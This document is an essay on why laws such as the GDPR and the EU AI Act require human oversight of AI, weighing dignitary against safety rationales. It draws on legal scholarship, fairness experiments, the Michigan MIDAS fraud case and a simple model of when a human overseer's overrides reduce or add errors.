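# Dignitary and safety rationales for legally required human oversight of AI

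## Why does the law require a human to oversee AI?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence is the monitoring of an AI system by people who can correct, override or stop it. Several European Union laws require some form of human involvement, including the General Data Protection Regulation of 2016 (GDPR), which governs the use of personal data, and the AI Act of 2024, which governs AI systems. Governments outside Europe also call for it. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) reports more than forty government policies that call for a person somewhere in an algorithmic decision. Lawmakers rarely explain what that person is for. Two answers have been given, dignity and safety, and two simple cases show how they differ.

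Suppose a woman applies for a loan online, and within seconds a bank's credit-scoring system refuses her because it puts her risk of default above the bank's limit. Nobody at the bank has opened her file. Suppose, too, that the system is right about her, and that a careful loan officer with the same papers would also have refused. The GDPR still treats this as a problem. Its recital 71 (recitals are the explanatory statements before a law's articles) gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a solely automated decision, meaning a decision about a person with no meaningful human part in it (Official Journal of the European Union, 2016). Luxembourg's data protection authority, the CNPD, has a page called *Your bank refuses to give you a loan* for customers who are told that the "system does not want" to lend. The woman's complaint would be that a machine alone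 judged her, even though its assessment was correct.

Software that runs a regional power grid reads the state of the lines, shifts load between them and can shut a section down. It does not score people or keep files on them. A blackout would hurt a great many people, but it would not involve judging any of them. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page explains that EU law counts safety software for electricity supply as high-risk because its failure could endanger life and health and disrupt social and economic activity. Software that only forecasts demand falls outside this category, because other equipment handles the core safety functions. The public needs the person in the control room to notice when the software goes wrong and to be able to stop it.

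The dignitary rationale holds that decision-makers owe human involvement to the person they are deciding about, whether or not it makes the decision more accurate. A loan decision raises only this concern. The safety rationale, the only one that applies to an electricity grid, holds that the law requires human involvement because it lets people catch a system's errors and halt its harms. The AI Act nevertheless puts both cases under one rule. Its Annex III, reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists safety components in electricity supply at point 2 and creditworthiness scoring at point 5.

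### Two tests

Most real systems are harder to classify than these two. One way to tell which rationale a duty rests on is to ask whether it would still be justified if the machine were proven to make fewer errors than a person.

A duty of human oversight based on dignity would still apply if AI became more accurate than people, because accuracy isn't its purpose. Crootof and colleagues give the example of criminal sentencing. Even if an algorithm could predict reoffending better than a judge (they call this "an immense if!"), the value of having a human judge might still be a reason to keep one at the centre of the process.

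A duty of oversight based on safety would eventually lose its justification as AI improves, but not as soon as the system errs less often than a person. The two may make different mistakes, so an overseer who catches a few of the system's can still improve on the system alone. The duty therefore depends on whether the system does better with an overseer than without one. Suppose the system is wrong in 2% of cases and the overseer catches half of those errors, saving one case in a hundred. If she also overturns slightly more than 1% of the correct outputs, that gain disappears, and so does the safety justification. Sterz and colleagues accept this consequence in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), where they say that oversight should not be an end in itself and that human involvement has to make things better in some regard.

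The other test is whether a person who never sees the individual case would satisfy the duty. In the control room, such a person plainly would, since there is no individual case to see. That isn't enough for the loan applicant, because the bank's risk manager may study default figures every month and carefully retune the model without anyone having considered her. As *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) describes it, dignity requires that a decision capable of doing her significant harm rest on "respectful deliberation" that weighs her particular circumstances, though the decision need not be in her favour.

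If a remote supervisor is enough, this second test shows that the duty is about safety. If not, the test is inconclusive, because the duty may still be about safety when some errors can only be seen up close. Crootof and colleagues imagine a system that estimates the risk of a medical treatment on the assumption that blood transfusions are available. For a patient who is a practising Jehovah's Witness the estimate is wrong, and only a physician who knows the patient will notice. She has to look at the individual case, but she does so to get the estimate right, which is a safety purpose. In cases like this, the first test is needed to tell which rationale applies.

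### Nine jobs for one human

There are reasons besides safety and dignity to have a person work alongside a machine. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that a policymaker might have in mind for a "human in the loop", which they define as an individual involved in a particular algorithmic decision. The right-hand column below, which is not part of their list, applies the two rationales to each role.

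| Role | What the person is there to do | Rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Improve the output | Safety |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | Safety |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | Partly dignitary |
| Dignitary | Protect the dignity of the affected person | Dignitary |
| Accountability | Carry liability or blame | Neither |
| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about automation | Neither |
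| Friction | Slow the system down | Neither |
| "Warm body" | Keep a human in the job | Neither |
| Interface | Help users deal with the system | Neither |

Corrective work includes fixing plain mistakes, adjusting a generally sound output to unusual circumstances, and countering bias. MIDAS, a system that Michigan's unemployment insurance agency used to find fraud, shows the harm that plain mistakes can do when no one corrects them. It flagged people, sent questionnaires to mailboxes they often did not check, and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds when they did not answer, all without human involvement. A later audit found that 93% of its findings were wrong, compared with 44% in cases that a human had reviewed. The two groups of cases may have differed, so the gap does not reliably measure how much the reviewers helped, and 44% is still a very high error rate. After a class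 action, the state agreed to involve a person in every finding of fraud. Someone who lost wages to MIDAS could have complained under either the dignitary or the safety rationale, which is typical of the cases that reach the courts.

Human oversight can make a system more resilient by letting a person step in when the AI fails. For example, a pilot can take the controls when the autopilot puts the aircraft into a dive. She is there to handle such failures, not to improve the autopilot's average performance.

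The dignitary role has a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, having a human decide is itself what keeps the affected person from being treated as an object. In the weak form, which Crootof and colleagues find "perhaps more palatable", the human matters because she brings in individual context or gives the affected person a chance to contest the outcome. Proof that the machine makes fewer errors would defeat neither form, because a low error rate does not give anyone a hearing. But only the weak form would be undermined if a machine could one day listen, take in new facts and change its answer as well as an official does.

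Giving reasons serves dignity when the reasons are for the affected person, who needs them to decide whether to accept a refusal or fight it. But reasons can also serve the institution. Crootof and colleagues cite a study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Ezra Waldman in which people saw a decision as less legitimate the more AI was involved, though how the decision-maker had gathered the data mattered far more than who or what decided. Crootof and colleagues infer that a human could make a decision look more legitimate whether or not her explanation is accurate. A clerk who makes up a rationale for an output she does not understand reassures the public but gives the applicant nothing useful.

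The remaining roles serve other interests. A person may be in the loop to take the blame, which requires no real power. Crootof and colleagues borrow the term "moral crumple zone" from the researcher M.C. Elish for an operator who absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and its builders. After the destroyer USS John McCain collided with another vessel in 2017, killing ten sailors, the US Navy charged the captain with homicide. It then committed nearly half a billion dollars to fitting its destroyers over the next decade with a modified version of the navigation system that had confused his crew. A more benign role is to add friction. A regulator could require human approval of individual trades simply because people are slow and high-frequency trading does its damage through speed. This may well prevent harm even if the approver never catches an error.

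The "warm body" role protects the worker's job and may even harm the affected person, as when a doctor keeps a task that she performs worse than the machine. Crootof and colleagues warn that professions tend to present this job protection as error correction. They also suspect that many humans in the loop today serve as stand-ins, a visible sign that someone has addressed concerns about automation.

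Lawmakers cannot specify what powers a human overseer needs without first stating the overseer's role. A person who corrects errors must be able to change the result, while one who explains a decision needs insight into how the system reached it but not the power to change it. Crootof and colleagues note that a person whose only role is to take the blame may need no power at all and may only have to be present.

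### The gate and the switch

Forms of human oversight differ in the human's position as well as her purpose. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a human in the loop approves each decision, a human on the loop monitors and steps in for exceptions, and a human over the loop sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. Writers use these terms loosely, and *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) proposes defining the first two by cause and effect.

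Human involvement is constitutive when the process cannot produce a decision without the human's contribution. Baum and Laux compare this to a gate. Involvement is corrective, like a switch, when the process produces decisions by default but the human can prevent, modify or override a decision, or change the process itself. An older engineering scale of automation treats this difference as a single step between levels 5 and 6. At level 5, the computer carries out a suggestion if the human approves it; at level 6, it goes ahead unless she vetoes it within a limited time. If the human falls asleep, a level 5 system stops, but a level 6 system carries on.

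One car can involve both kinds of oversight. The driver is a gate for lane changes if she must confirm each one, and a switch for routing if the car picks the route and she may overrule it. She is neither during emergency braking, which happens too fast for her to intervene, but someone may still adjust the sensitivity of the brakes beforehand. Baum and Laux count that adjustment as corrective too, provided people can revisit the setting in light of how the system behaves. They also count periodic review of logs, which changes future decisions but not past ones. Such review can be valuable for a grid operator, but it comes too late for the woman refused a loan and helps the next applicant instead.

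On this account, an overseer is by definition a switch, meaning someone who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to monitor the system consciously and intervene where necessary so as to reduce its risks substantially. She doesn't have to take part in every decision. Because the definition includes risk reduction, it already assumes the safety rationale. A clerk who has to click "approve" on every file is a gate and may oversee nothing. If she approves whatever the system recommends, because she is in a hurry or because of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output), Baum and Laux would expect better protection from a switch that works. One person can be both a switch and a gate, but she then has to check a process she is part of.

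Gates correspond to dignity and switches to safety only roughly. A driver's confirmation of a lane change is a gate that exists for safety, and a switch can also serve dignity. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) gives the example of Jane, a customer who can telephone her insurer and ask a human to reconsider the automated decision that shaped her contract. This is human review, in which a person reconsiders one decision, usually at the request of the person affected. The reviewer is a switch because no human took part in the automated decision, but Jane can use this switch herself to have a person look at her case. EU law has several labels for such arrangements. Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto, in Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025), distinguish the "oversight" of the AI Act from the "intervention" of the GDPR and the "review" of complaints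 that online platforms must offer, and they ask for shared definitions of all three.

### Two legal lineages

The rationales differ partly because the rules come from different areas of law. Data protection law is the older source. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions. Its predecessor, Article 15 of the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive, was modelled on a provision in France's Data Protection Act of 1978, according to *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025). The AI Act comes from product safety law. Its high-risk class covers products regulated by EU laws on machinery, toys and medical devices, as well as the uses listed in Annex III, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *High-risk AI systems* page. Article 14 of the Act requires the provider, the body that develops a system or places it on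 the market, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. This oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, according to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The duty applies to the Annex III uses from 2 December 2027 and to the regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. Crootof and colleagues quote Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, who observed when the Act was still a draft that human oversight typically relates to dignity in data protection law and to minimising risks in the AI Act. The AI Act still protects dignity to some extent, because dignity is itself a fundamental right.

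## Does being judged by a machine injure a person's dignity?

The bank in the earlier example refused a loan to a woman who was likely to default, and a careful officer would have refused her too. If she still has a complaint, it must be about how the bank decided. Legal scholars have explained that complaint in four ways. In the first two, the bank treated her as an object or subjected her to a judge that could never be in her position. These explanations support the strong form of the dignitary role, in which a human's presence itself shows respect. In the other two, the bank failed to consider her as an individual or gave her no chance to answer. These support the weak form, in which the human matters because of what they do.

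Each account needs a specific definition of dignity, because the word alone explains little. The legal scholar Aziz Huq (2020) cites a survey of US Supreme Court opinions in *A Right to a Human Decision* that found five different senses of "dignity". He thinks the term is useful only once a fuller moral theory defines it.

### The data shadow

When the European Commission proposed the law that became the 1995 Data Protection Directive, in 1990, it warned of institutions making decisions about people based solely on their "data shadow". Lee Bygrave, a scholar of data protection law, examined that worry in 2001. The argument behind it is that respecting a person means treating her as someone with a point of view, and not only as a set of measurable properties. An automated system deals only with measurable properties, so on this view a decision based solely on its output fails to respect her,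 however accurate it is. Tal Zarsky, writing about the GDPR in 2017, described a simpler version of the belief, that someone facing a crucial decision deserves to have a human address it.

Human bureaucracies also reduce people to files. A loan officer handling postal applications in 1970 saw an income, an address and a payment history, and usually did not meet the applicant. If deciding from a record is degrading in itself, tax offices and insurers were degrading people long before they had computers, and a law aimed only at machines would miss most of the problem.

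A defender can reply that the officer might have noticed something odd in a covering letter and made a phone call. On this view, respect lies in her ability to notice the person behind the record, even if she seldom uses it. But this reply shifts to the weak form of the argument, which values the human for something she can do. It gives no reason to value an officer whose instructions forbid her to depart from the scorecard.

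Solove and Matsumi (2024) defend the claim about measurable properties more directly. They argue that automated decisions often rely on quantifiable data and leave out the rest, which changes the nature of the decision. Human lives, unlike perhaps the weather, do not reduce well to numbers. They add that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms are not yet ready to handle and might never be. The "not yet" makes the objection depend on what machines can currently do, whereas the strong form of the objection has to hold against any machine.

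Zarsky himself argued in 2013 that the strong view is anachronistic. Huq similarly suggests that what seems dehumanising today may seem sensible and mundane to our children. If so, the demand for a human decision-maker may be little more than an aesthetic preference about how one deals with the state.

The objection that the insult is only a matter of convention is weaker than it looks, because many forms of respect rest on convention and still matter while the convention lasts. An employer who dismisses someone of twenty years' service by automated text message insults him, even if the severance terms are generous and people may no longer mind such messages in 2060. The objection does defeat the claim that machine judgment is degrading everywhere and always. Meg Leta Jones's 2017 history of the subject also supports this conclusion. She found that European law developed a right to a human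 in the loop to protect dignity, while American law promoted full automation because computers seemed fair and objective. If the insult depends on convention, the same automated refusal could insult someone in one country and not in the other.

### A judge who could stand in the dock

Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson avoid the problem of files by focusing on the judge instead of the information. Frank Pasquale sets out their 2019 argument in a review for Jotwell, a site where law professors recommend new scholarship. They argue that citizens in a democracy judge one another under rules they have imposed on themselves. That holds only if the roles are reversible, so that the person judging could have been the person judged. A machine cannot go to prison, lose its benefits or feel shame, so it cannot give the kind of judgment that citizens owe each other, even if it is more accurate.

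Brennan-Marquez and Henderson state the strong form most clearly. They say that reversibility has intrinsic value, whether or not it improves decisions, and they ask what should happen if every practical argument for human judges one day fails. They use the jury as their model. Jurors respond to judging as human beings rather than as officials, so they acknowledge the burden that judgment places on the accused, even when a professional judge would have reached the same verdict.

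Because the argument begins from self-government, it applies to courts and public agencies and doesn't establish a general right to a human decision. A bank employee who turns down a loan is not governing anyone on behalf of her fellow citizens, so the applicant can't complain that the bank has broken a democratic bond. Reversibility is also rather hypothetical in practice, since a well-paid judge is unlikely ever to claim unemployment benefit. If the mere possibility of being in the claimant's position is enough, the officials who set a machine's thresholds might satisfy the requirement, because they too could fall below those thresholds.

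Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could answer that an official who picks a threshold never has to face its effect on anybody. Pasquale stresses this point, and wants people to be able to plead their case to someone who can viscerally understand the boredom and violence of a prison stay. But we might want such a judge because she would take more care, and Brennan-Marquez and Henderson say that reversibility leads decision-makers to take the process seriously. To the extent that the argument relies on care, proof that a machine weighed cases more carefully would undercut it. The argument would then have to rest on equal standing, the principle that nobody should be condemned by something that could never be condemned itself. This principle seems compelling for criminal punishment but much less so for parking permits.

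Pasquale (2019), in *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines*, argues that due process is communication between persons, so a responsible person has to express the reasons for a legal decision in language. His example of law without such a person is a red-light camera that imposes a fine nobody can appeal and takes the money straight from the driver's bank account. No decision-maker's bias affects the driver, but responsibility has moved to the people who wrote the code, where she can't see it. He accepts some automation, such as a chatbot that issues fishing licences. Language models can now write fluent reasons, which Pasquale could not have assumed in 2019, so his argument now depends mainly on the requirement that the person be responsible, because a model can explain a refusal without anyone vouching for the explanation.

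### Deciding the individual case

In a 2022 article, Reuben Binns used the term "individual justice" for the idea that a decision-maker should assess each case on its own merits, without generalising from other cases. The argument for human involvement is that fairness to a person requires individual justice, which a statistical model cannot provide alone because it works by generalising from other people. A human therefore has to supply the individual assessment.

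People generalise constantly too. A loan officer who distrusts applicants with three jobs in two years is using a statistical model of her own, built from fewer cases and never tested. But she may differ from the software in being able to ask whether her rule fits the applicant in front of her, and to consider facts that the form doesn't cover.

Huq retells the data scientist Cathy O'Neil's account of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was denied federal housing assistance because she failed an automated background check that gathered its data from the web. The check had flagged her by mistake, and this came to light only because one conscientious official looked into it. The story is a persuasive argument for human review, but it is about an error, and if the check had been right about Taylor, the official's attention would have changed nothing.

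An applicant can also object to a decision without claiming that the prediction behind it is wrong. Suppose the loan applicant's debts date from a marriage in which her husband borrowed heavily in her name. The bank's prediction may still be correct, because she has to repay those debts and may well default. She accepts the prediction but argues that it shouldn't settle the matter, because the bank should not hold those debts against her. A lower error rate wouldn't answer that argument, so individual attention has some value apart from accuracy. But two officers may respond differently to the same story, and an applicant who tells it badly may lose out to one who tells it well.

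### A chance to answer

Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argued in 2021 for a right to contest decisions made by AI. The premises for such a right come from older legal theory. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) quotes the philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who holds that law respects people by treating them as having their own view of how a rule applies to them. People don't get that respect from a system that issues a result and accepts no reply, so anyone subject to its decisions should be able to put arguments to it and have them considered.

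That conclusion doesn't mention a human, and it requires one only if nothing else can consider an argument. Chen and colleagues also quote the legal theorist Lon Fuller, who held that adjudication lets the affected party take part in a special way, by presenting proofs and reasoned arguments. From this they infer that automated adjudication is a contradiction in terms to the extent that machines cannot respond to reasons.

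Huq doubts that taking part in a decision about oneself has much value apart from its effect on the result. He looks for such value in the American right to counsel, where one would most expect to find it. Most criminal defendants speak through lawyers, so in his view the right protects their choice of an agent rather than their personal involvement. Defendants who represent themselves must follow rules they may barely understand. This isn't a strong objection, because choosing who will speak for you is one way of having a say, and a system that accepts no submissions prevents both the client and the lawyer from speaking.

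He is more convincing when he questions whether a human decision-maker is good for dignity. In busy welfare offices and criminal courts, an official may rank a person within minutes. The claimant has to expose her failings to a powerful stranger who may simply dislike her, possibly in front of others. An impersonal machine would spare her this. Some claimants would surely prefer it, which counts against any law that imposes a human decision-maker on everyone. The objection does not apply to a right to ask for a human, because a claimant who dreads the interview need not ask for one.

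Huq also considers a person who doesn't think the decision was wrong but hopes a human will go easy on her. He replies that mercy is discretionary, so nobody can have a right to it. That is correct, but it doesn't apply to the applicant with her ex-husband's debts. She is giving the bank a reason to treat her differently, and a good reason would apply equally to anyone in her position.

### Does the weak form collapse into safety?

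The arguments from individual justice and from the chance to answer both value the human reviewer for what she does, so they face a dilemma. If hearing the affected person leads to better decisions, this weak form of the dignitary rationale looks like the safety rationale applied to one case at a time. If the hearing would never change a decision, the reviewer seems to contribute only her presence, and the weak form has turned into the strong form, which values that presence in itself.

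Much of the weak form is about safety. Catherine Taylor needed someone to catch a mistake, and so did the patient in the previous section whose refusal of blood transfusions made a risk estimate wrong. In both cases, the duty to involve a human would lapse if the system became good enough at finding such facts itself.

The applicant with her ex-husband's debts is different, because she asks for a judgment about which facts should count. If ignoring a good reason is a kind of error, as a critic might say, then nobody can prove that a machine makes fewer errors than a person. Such a proof needs an agreed list of right answers, and the applicant and the bank disagree about what the right answer is. A safety regulator can count defaults, but not the times a bank ought to have overlooked a risk of default.

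Reasons are also valuable when the decision doesn't change. A bank's reviewer might have full power to reverse refusals but, after a year of reading appeals, find that every refusal was justified. She would not have improved the bank's accuracy, but each applicant would have received a reply to their own argument from someone who would have acted on it if it had been good. Applicants could use that reply to decide whether to accept the refusal, change their finances or go to court. This is a dignitary reason to keep the reviewer's job, even though the safety rationale would favor ending it.

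The weak form therefore supports only a case for a hearing, and a hearing needs a human only while machines cannot provide one. The best dignitary reasons for human oversight concern listening and answering, which a machine might someday do. The reasons that would rule out a machine forever depend on social convention or on equality between citizens, and they apply to fewer decisions. Pasquale's point about responsibility may narrow the gap between these two sets of reasons, since an official who gives a reason can be made to stand by it.

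### Huq's well-calibrated machine

Huq concludes that no moral argument supports a general right to a human decision. He argues partly that such a right can harm the people it is supposed to protect, which he calls "undue process", a phrase from the legal scholar Adam Samaha. A human reviewer may introduce more errors than she corrects. If only people who receive an unfavorable decision can ask for review, the new errors will also tend to go in the same direction.

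Huq's main example is the US federal sentencing guidelines, which involved no AI but worked as a very simple algorithm, turning features of a case into a range of sentences. In 2005 the Supreme Court ruled that judges no longer had to follow them. Differences between judges then grew sharply, almost doubling in some jurisdictions, and according to some studies racial disparities grew as well. The example shows that discretion can make punishment less equal, but not that the less equal sentences were less accurate, because nobody knows what the correct sentences were. Huq acknowledges that judges might have been tailoring sentences to features of offenders that the guidelines missed, though he doubts it.

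Huq proposes a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a human one. In statistics, a risk score is well calibrated if predicted frequencies match real ones, so that about 200 of 1,000 people with a 20% score default. Huq uses the term more broadly. The legal scholar Cary Coglianese, writing in Notice & Comment, a Yale blog on regulation, describes such a decision as one that also covers due process and privacy. In *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, a Psyche article for general readers, Huq says that a person has a claim to treatment by a good instrument, not to a correct result in her own case. He imagines wealthy parents appealing against low grades that their children deserved. If the human reviewers give way, the grades as a whole become less accurate, so he says review should look at how the tool performs overall and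 how to improve it.

The proposal would help people harmed by a bad system, but not someone who accepts that the system is good and still wants a hearing. Suppose the bank refuses all 1,000 applicants with a score of 20%. About 800 of them would have repaid, but none of them could complain that the score was miscalibrated, because it is perfectly calibrated. The bank can also meet the statistical part of the duty without anyone looking at an application. By the tests in the previous section, that part of Huq's right belongs to the safety rationale, although individuals would enforce it.

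Suppose that human review of 10,000 refusals would correct 50 mistakes and introduce 80 new ones. Huq would abandon the review, because it leaves 30 more people with the wrong result. A defender of the dignitary rationale would have to say that 10,000 hearings justify 30 additional mistakes. That position is defensible for prison sentences or child custody, where the person has a great deal at stake and much to explain, but it is harder to defend for small loans. Coglianese sides with Huq in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, where he supports a right to better decisions whether they come from people or machines. This doesn't settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about whether a hearing is part of what makes a decision good.

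### The clerk with no authority

A law that requires human involvement can result in a person who only appears to make the decision. In *Strange Loops*, Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019) distinguish between whether a human has real influence over a case and whether one seems to. They use the term "skeuomorphic humanity" for cases where a person or a lifelike interface is the public face of a process that a machine controls. The term comes from the design practice of keeping an old feature as ornament, such as the shutter click on a phone camera.

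Their everyday example is a motor vehicle office. A driver tries to register her car, and a clerk tells her that the office won't accept a digital insurance card. Dealing with a human suggests that a good argument or a moving enough story might help. She makes her case, and the clerk explains that he has no authority to make exceptions.

Brennan-Marquez and colleagues call this a bait-and-switch. The driver is no more likely to succeed than she would have been with a machine, and she has also been misled. They argue that such mismatches can alienate people, injure their dignity and deprive them of a meaningful opportunity to contest decisions. People also tend to disclose more to systems that seem human, so a benefits claimant might describe an illness or a divorce to an official who can do nothing with the information. With a plain notice that software had decided, she could have spent that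 time looking for someone with the power to help.

The clerk is a problem for the strong form of the claim. If a human's presence itself shows respect, the clerk's presence should have made things better. Defenders can reasonably reply that they always meant the presence of the person who decides, but then much of the value comes from that person's authority.

Sometimes a person without authority does show respect. In 2019, a doctor appeared on a robot's video screen in an American hospital to tell a patient that he was dying. The family felt that such news should come from a person in the room. *Strange Loops* treats this as a dignitary reason for having a human present, even though this has no bearing on the medical decision. Nobody believes that a doctor at the bedside can change the prognosis, whereas the clerk does harm because the driver reasonably thinks the clerk can change the rule.

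Systems that appear automated but rely on hidden workers, as some content moderation does, also mislead people. Users blame the software for a human's mistake, and may then demand human review of a decision that a human already made.

### What people say about fairness

Some of these arguments include claims about how people experience machine judgment, which experiments can test. Chen and colleagues ran two such experiments in the United States. In the first, in September 2020, 1,710 people each read a story about a man named John Smith. He was seeking a refund for a camera, bail on a drugs charge, or a lighter sentence for manslaughter, and he was always refused. The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether an outsider could work out how the decision was reached. Participants then rated the fairness of the procedure from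 1 to 7. The second experiment, in March 2021, used only the bail story, with 5,086 people.

| Change in the procedure | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm in place of a human | −0.466 | −0.578 |
| Hearing in place of none | +0.297 | +0.287 |
| Interpretable decision in place of an opaque one | +0.305 | +0.295 |

People rated the human as fairer by about half a point, even though the stories described both the human and the algorithm as very accurate. A hearing raised both ratings, by amounts that did not detectably differ, although John's hearing before the algorithm meant speaking to a computer that transcribed his words and assessed his credibility and emotions. In the second experiment, the average gains from a hearing and from an interpretable decision add up to 0.582, which nearly equals the drop in ratings from using an algorithm. An algorithm that offers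 both therefore rates about as well as a human who offers neither, but the gap returns if the human offers both too.

Chen and colleagues also examined why the gap exists. Participants' beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness explained more of it than their beliefs about whether John had a voice or whether the judge understood him, which fits the safety rationale better than the dignitary one. This evidence is tentative because the experimenters could randomly assign John's judge but not participants' beliefs about the judge. The participants were also bystanders, and people reading about someone else's bail hearing may not notice what it is like to have no one to talk to.

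*Ruled by robots* (2024) reports an online experiment in which participants, with their own money at stake, chose whether a human or an algorithm would redistribute earnings. Over 60% chose the algorithm, and worries about human bias did not explain the choice. But participants viewed the decisions that humans made more favourably, and their ratings depended mainly on how much they stood to gain and on their own ideas of fairness. It is not obvious whether people's choice of decision-maker or their satisfaction with the decision is the better measure of respect.

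Other findings suggest that people care about more than who decides. Henning and Langenbach's *Bridging the Human–AI Fairness Gap* reports that giving reasons makes public decisions seem fairer. Martin and Waldman's finding about data gathering, described in the previous section, also suggests this. These results favour the weak form because they concern what a decision-maker does for the person.

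The newest experiments are harder to reconcile with either form. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, asked 7,651 people about sentencing, bail and arbitration. The fairness gap disappeared when a human saw an algorithm's recommendation and made the final decision, even if the human barely scrutinised the recommendation. The gap closed completely among White and conservative participants but only partially among some others.

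If ratings like these measured dignity, a government could protect it by hiring people to glance at a screen. But a bail defendant whose judge barely looks at the recommendation has nobody considering his argument, and the public's satisfaction does him no good. People can feel respected by a procedure that ignores them and insulted by one that treats them well. Acting on public feeling can also do harm. Huq mentions that Flint, Michigan, gave up a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes after residents objected, and went back to having people choose where to look, which found far fewer.

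Perceptions do matter to the version of the strong form that rests on convention, which holds that automated judgment insults people because of what it currently means to them. On that view, a gap of half a point out of seven suggests a real but modest insult. Coglianese suggests that the public's preference for human decisions may fade in time. If it does, that version will lose its force, but a defendant with something to say will still need someone, or something, able to consider it and change the result.

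## Does a human overseer make an AI system safer?

The safety rationale, unlike the dignitary one, justifies an overseer only by the harm she prevents. Whether she prevents any is a factual question that depends on her job. An overseer might correct single errors, correct a bias that runs through many decisions, or stop a failing system, and she can be valuable at one of these tasks but useless at another.

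### The arithmetic of overriding

Take a system that gives yes-or-no answers, such as whether a benefit claim is fraudulent, and an overseer who can reverse any of them. With only two possible answers, reversing a wrong one makes it right, and reversing a right one makes it wrong. Let *e* be the share of the system's outputs that are wrong, *d* the share of those errors that she catches, and *f* the share of correct outputs that she wrongly overrides. She leaves *e*(1 − *d*) errors standing and adds (1 − *e*)*f* of her own, so the final error rate is

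*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

This is lower than *e* only if *e·d* is greater than (1 − *e*)*·f*, which means she has to remove more errors than she introduces.

Suppose a human overseer catches 40% of an AI system's errors and wrongly overrides 2% of its correct outputs. If the system is wrong 10% of the time, she lowers the error rate to 7.8%. If it is wrong only 2% of the time, she raises the error rate to about 3.2%.

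| System's error rate | Errors she misses | Errors she adds | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 600 | 180 | 7.8% |
| 5% | 300 | 190 | 4.9% |
| 2% | 120 | 196 | 3.2% |
| 0.5% | 30 | 199 | 2.3% |

The overseer's skill is the same in every row, but a more accurate system gives her fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs to spoil. Her overrides reduce the total number of errors only if the system's error rate is above *f*/(*d* + *f*), which is 4.8% here. Although she is twenty times likelier to override a wrong output than a right one, she therefore adds errors to a system that is right 98% of the time, while reducing them in one that is right 90% of the time.

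The example assumes that *d* and *f* stay fixed as the system improves, but they probably won't. The errors that remain may be the hardest to spot, which would lower *d*. A reviewer who has learned to trust the system may also override it less, which would lower *f*.

The calculation also counts every error equally. Suppose the overseer checks only accusations of fraud, and accusing an innocent person is ten times as bad as letting a guilty one keep the money. She is then worth having if 10*·e·d* is greater than (1 − *e*)*·f*, and the break-even point falls from 4.8% to about 0.5%. Overriding can therefore stay justified for much longer as the system improves, if the errors she catches are the more harmful ones. But a legislator who relies on this has to say how many missed frauds are as bad as one false accusation.

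In a policy brief on the draft AI Act, Walter (2023) argues for using human overseers only where there is proof that they prevent harm in the case at hand. In practice, that means measuring *d* and *f*.

### What the investigators missed in Michigan

The two well-known error rates for MIDAS, the Michigan fraud system described earlier, are 93% without human reviewers and 44% with them, but they come from different counts, so comparing them does not reliably measure what reviewers add. The 93% comes from an early review of about 22,000 findings that the computer had made alone, of which the state upheld 1,462, according to the radio network Michigan Public (2017). The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final count, which covers 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed. In that count, the state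 reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that it had passed on to an investigator.

The gap between 85% and 44% does not show that investigators halved the error rate. The count includes only people who received a fraud penalty, so it leaves out anyone an investigator cleared. If both groups of cases had started with the same share of false accusations, reaching 44% would have required investigators to clear about 86% of the false accusations they received and none of the true ones. That would be remarkably good work, and it seems at least as likely that the cases they received were different to begin with.

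The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), published partway through the review of the investigators' cases, lists the reasons for the reversals. In 72% of them, the agency had averaged a claimant's wages for a quarter over its weeks and treated the result as proof that she had worked in weeks when she claimed benefits. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this practice. An investigator who followed the agency's rules would have confirmed these findings, because the rule itself was wrong. In another 15%, the agency reached the claimant and learned something new, which an investigator might have done the first time.

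A reviewer can only catch errors that she doesn't share with the system. Hiring more diligent investigators would have done little about the 72%. But the final review found that most people whose findings the state reversed had received money they weren't entitled to without intending to cheat. A wage record doesn't show intent, but an investigator can ask about it. Michigan law now requires human verification (Associated Press, 2017), which helps only if the person verifying asks about things the software didn't check.

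### Trusting the machine too much and too little

Automation bias lowers *d*. It can make people overlook a problem because the system raised no alarm, or follow the system's advice when other evidence contradicts it. A 1999 experiment cited in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* found both problems in student volunteers performing a simulated flight task. They followed automated recommendations that they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when they had automation. The same book cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer. Estimates of *d* based on a doctor's accuracy when she works alone will therefore be too high.

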